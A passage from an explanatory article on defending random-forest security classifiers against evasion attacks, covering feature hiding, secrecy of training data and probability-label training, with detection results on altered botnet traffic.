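Removing the features raised false alarms from about 2% of all alarms to 15%. Apruzzese and colleagues did not report how well the reduced forest handled altered traffic, so it is unclear whether the removal helped against attacks. The original set also included features calculated from the removed ones, such as bytes per second. If those stayed in, an attacker could still have influenced them.

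### Keeping information secret

An attacker who doesn't know the training data has more trouble imitating it. In the tests of mutual agreement analysis, far fewer altered documents passed as benign when the attacker didn't know the training data or didn't know the type of classifier. However, those attackers were not trying to avoid the uncertain range.

Sethi and colleagues instead propose hiding which features matter. They removed a random half of the features from the classifier, so that attackers couldn't learn the importance of those features from any number of test inputs. The careful attacker still evaded the classifier 99% of the time. But when they measured disagreement using all the features, 39% of the successful attacks were uncertain, up from 12%. A separate model trained only on the hidden features caught about half of the attacks. The defence lowered accuracy by up to 4.6 percentage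 points.

This protects against an attacker who learns only from the classifier's answers, but anyone with similar data could train their own model on all the features and discover which ones matter. An attacker who starts from a real harmless record would also copy the hidden features without knowing they are important.

Other experiments suggest that secrecy slows attackers down but doesn't stop them. Inputs built against other models also fooled a forest that judged loan applications, although the attacker had no access to the forest. Carlini and Wagner report breaking all ten image detectors without access to their parameters. An operator also can't easily tell how much an attacker has already learned.

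### Training on probability labels

Apruzzese and colleagues also tried to make the forest itself harder to evade. Ordinary training labels each example as entirely malicious or entirely benign. Their method uses probabilities instead, so the forest can learn that some examples are less typical of their class than others.

The method first trains an ordinary forest of *M* trees and records its vote share for each training example:

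$$y'_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} t_m(x_i)$$

Here *t_m*(*x_i*) is 1 if tree *m* labels example *i* malicious and 0 otherwise. If 69 of 100 trees vote "malicious", the new label is 0.69. A second forest learns to predict these values and classifies an input as malicious if its prediction is above 0.5.

The new labels probably stay close to the old ones. With bootstrap sampling, about 63% of the trees have trained on any given example. If those trees are fully grown, they almost always vote for its original label, so a malicious example gets a new label of at least about 0.63. The probabilities then indicate how doubtful an example is without changing its class.

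The researchers tested the method on the same botnet traffic. They created 810 sets of altered traffic by increasing up to four features by fixed amounts, such as adding a few seconds or a few hundred bytes to a connection. The table shows the average share of botnet traffic that each forest detected.

| Training method | Unaltered traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 96.8% | 25.7% |
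| Ordinary labels, with some altered traffic added | 97.0% | 49.9% |
| Probability labels | 97.5% | 51.5% |

Probability labels doubled detection of altered traffic without reducing accuracy on unaltered traffic, but the forest still missed almost half of the altered traffic. The labels did slightly better than adding altered examples to the training data, and they don't require the defender to predict what an attacker will change.

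It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the labels. The second forest predicts numbers and considers half of the features at each split, and Apruzzese and colleagues did not train the same kind of forest on ordinary labels for comparison. The first forest also trained on all of each family's malicious traffic, apparently including the part later used for testing, so information about the test data may have influenced the new labels.

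The fixed changes represent an attacker who can't interact with the detector and doesn't know its features. An earlier version of the method, built for neural networks, performed well until Carlini and Wagner designed attacks against it. Apruzzese and colleagues considered those attacks unrealistic because they assumed complete control of the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues did not test their own forest against an adaptive attacker.
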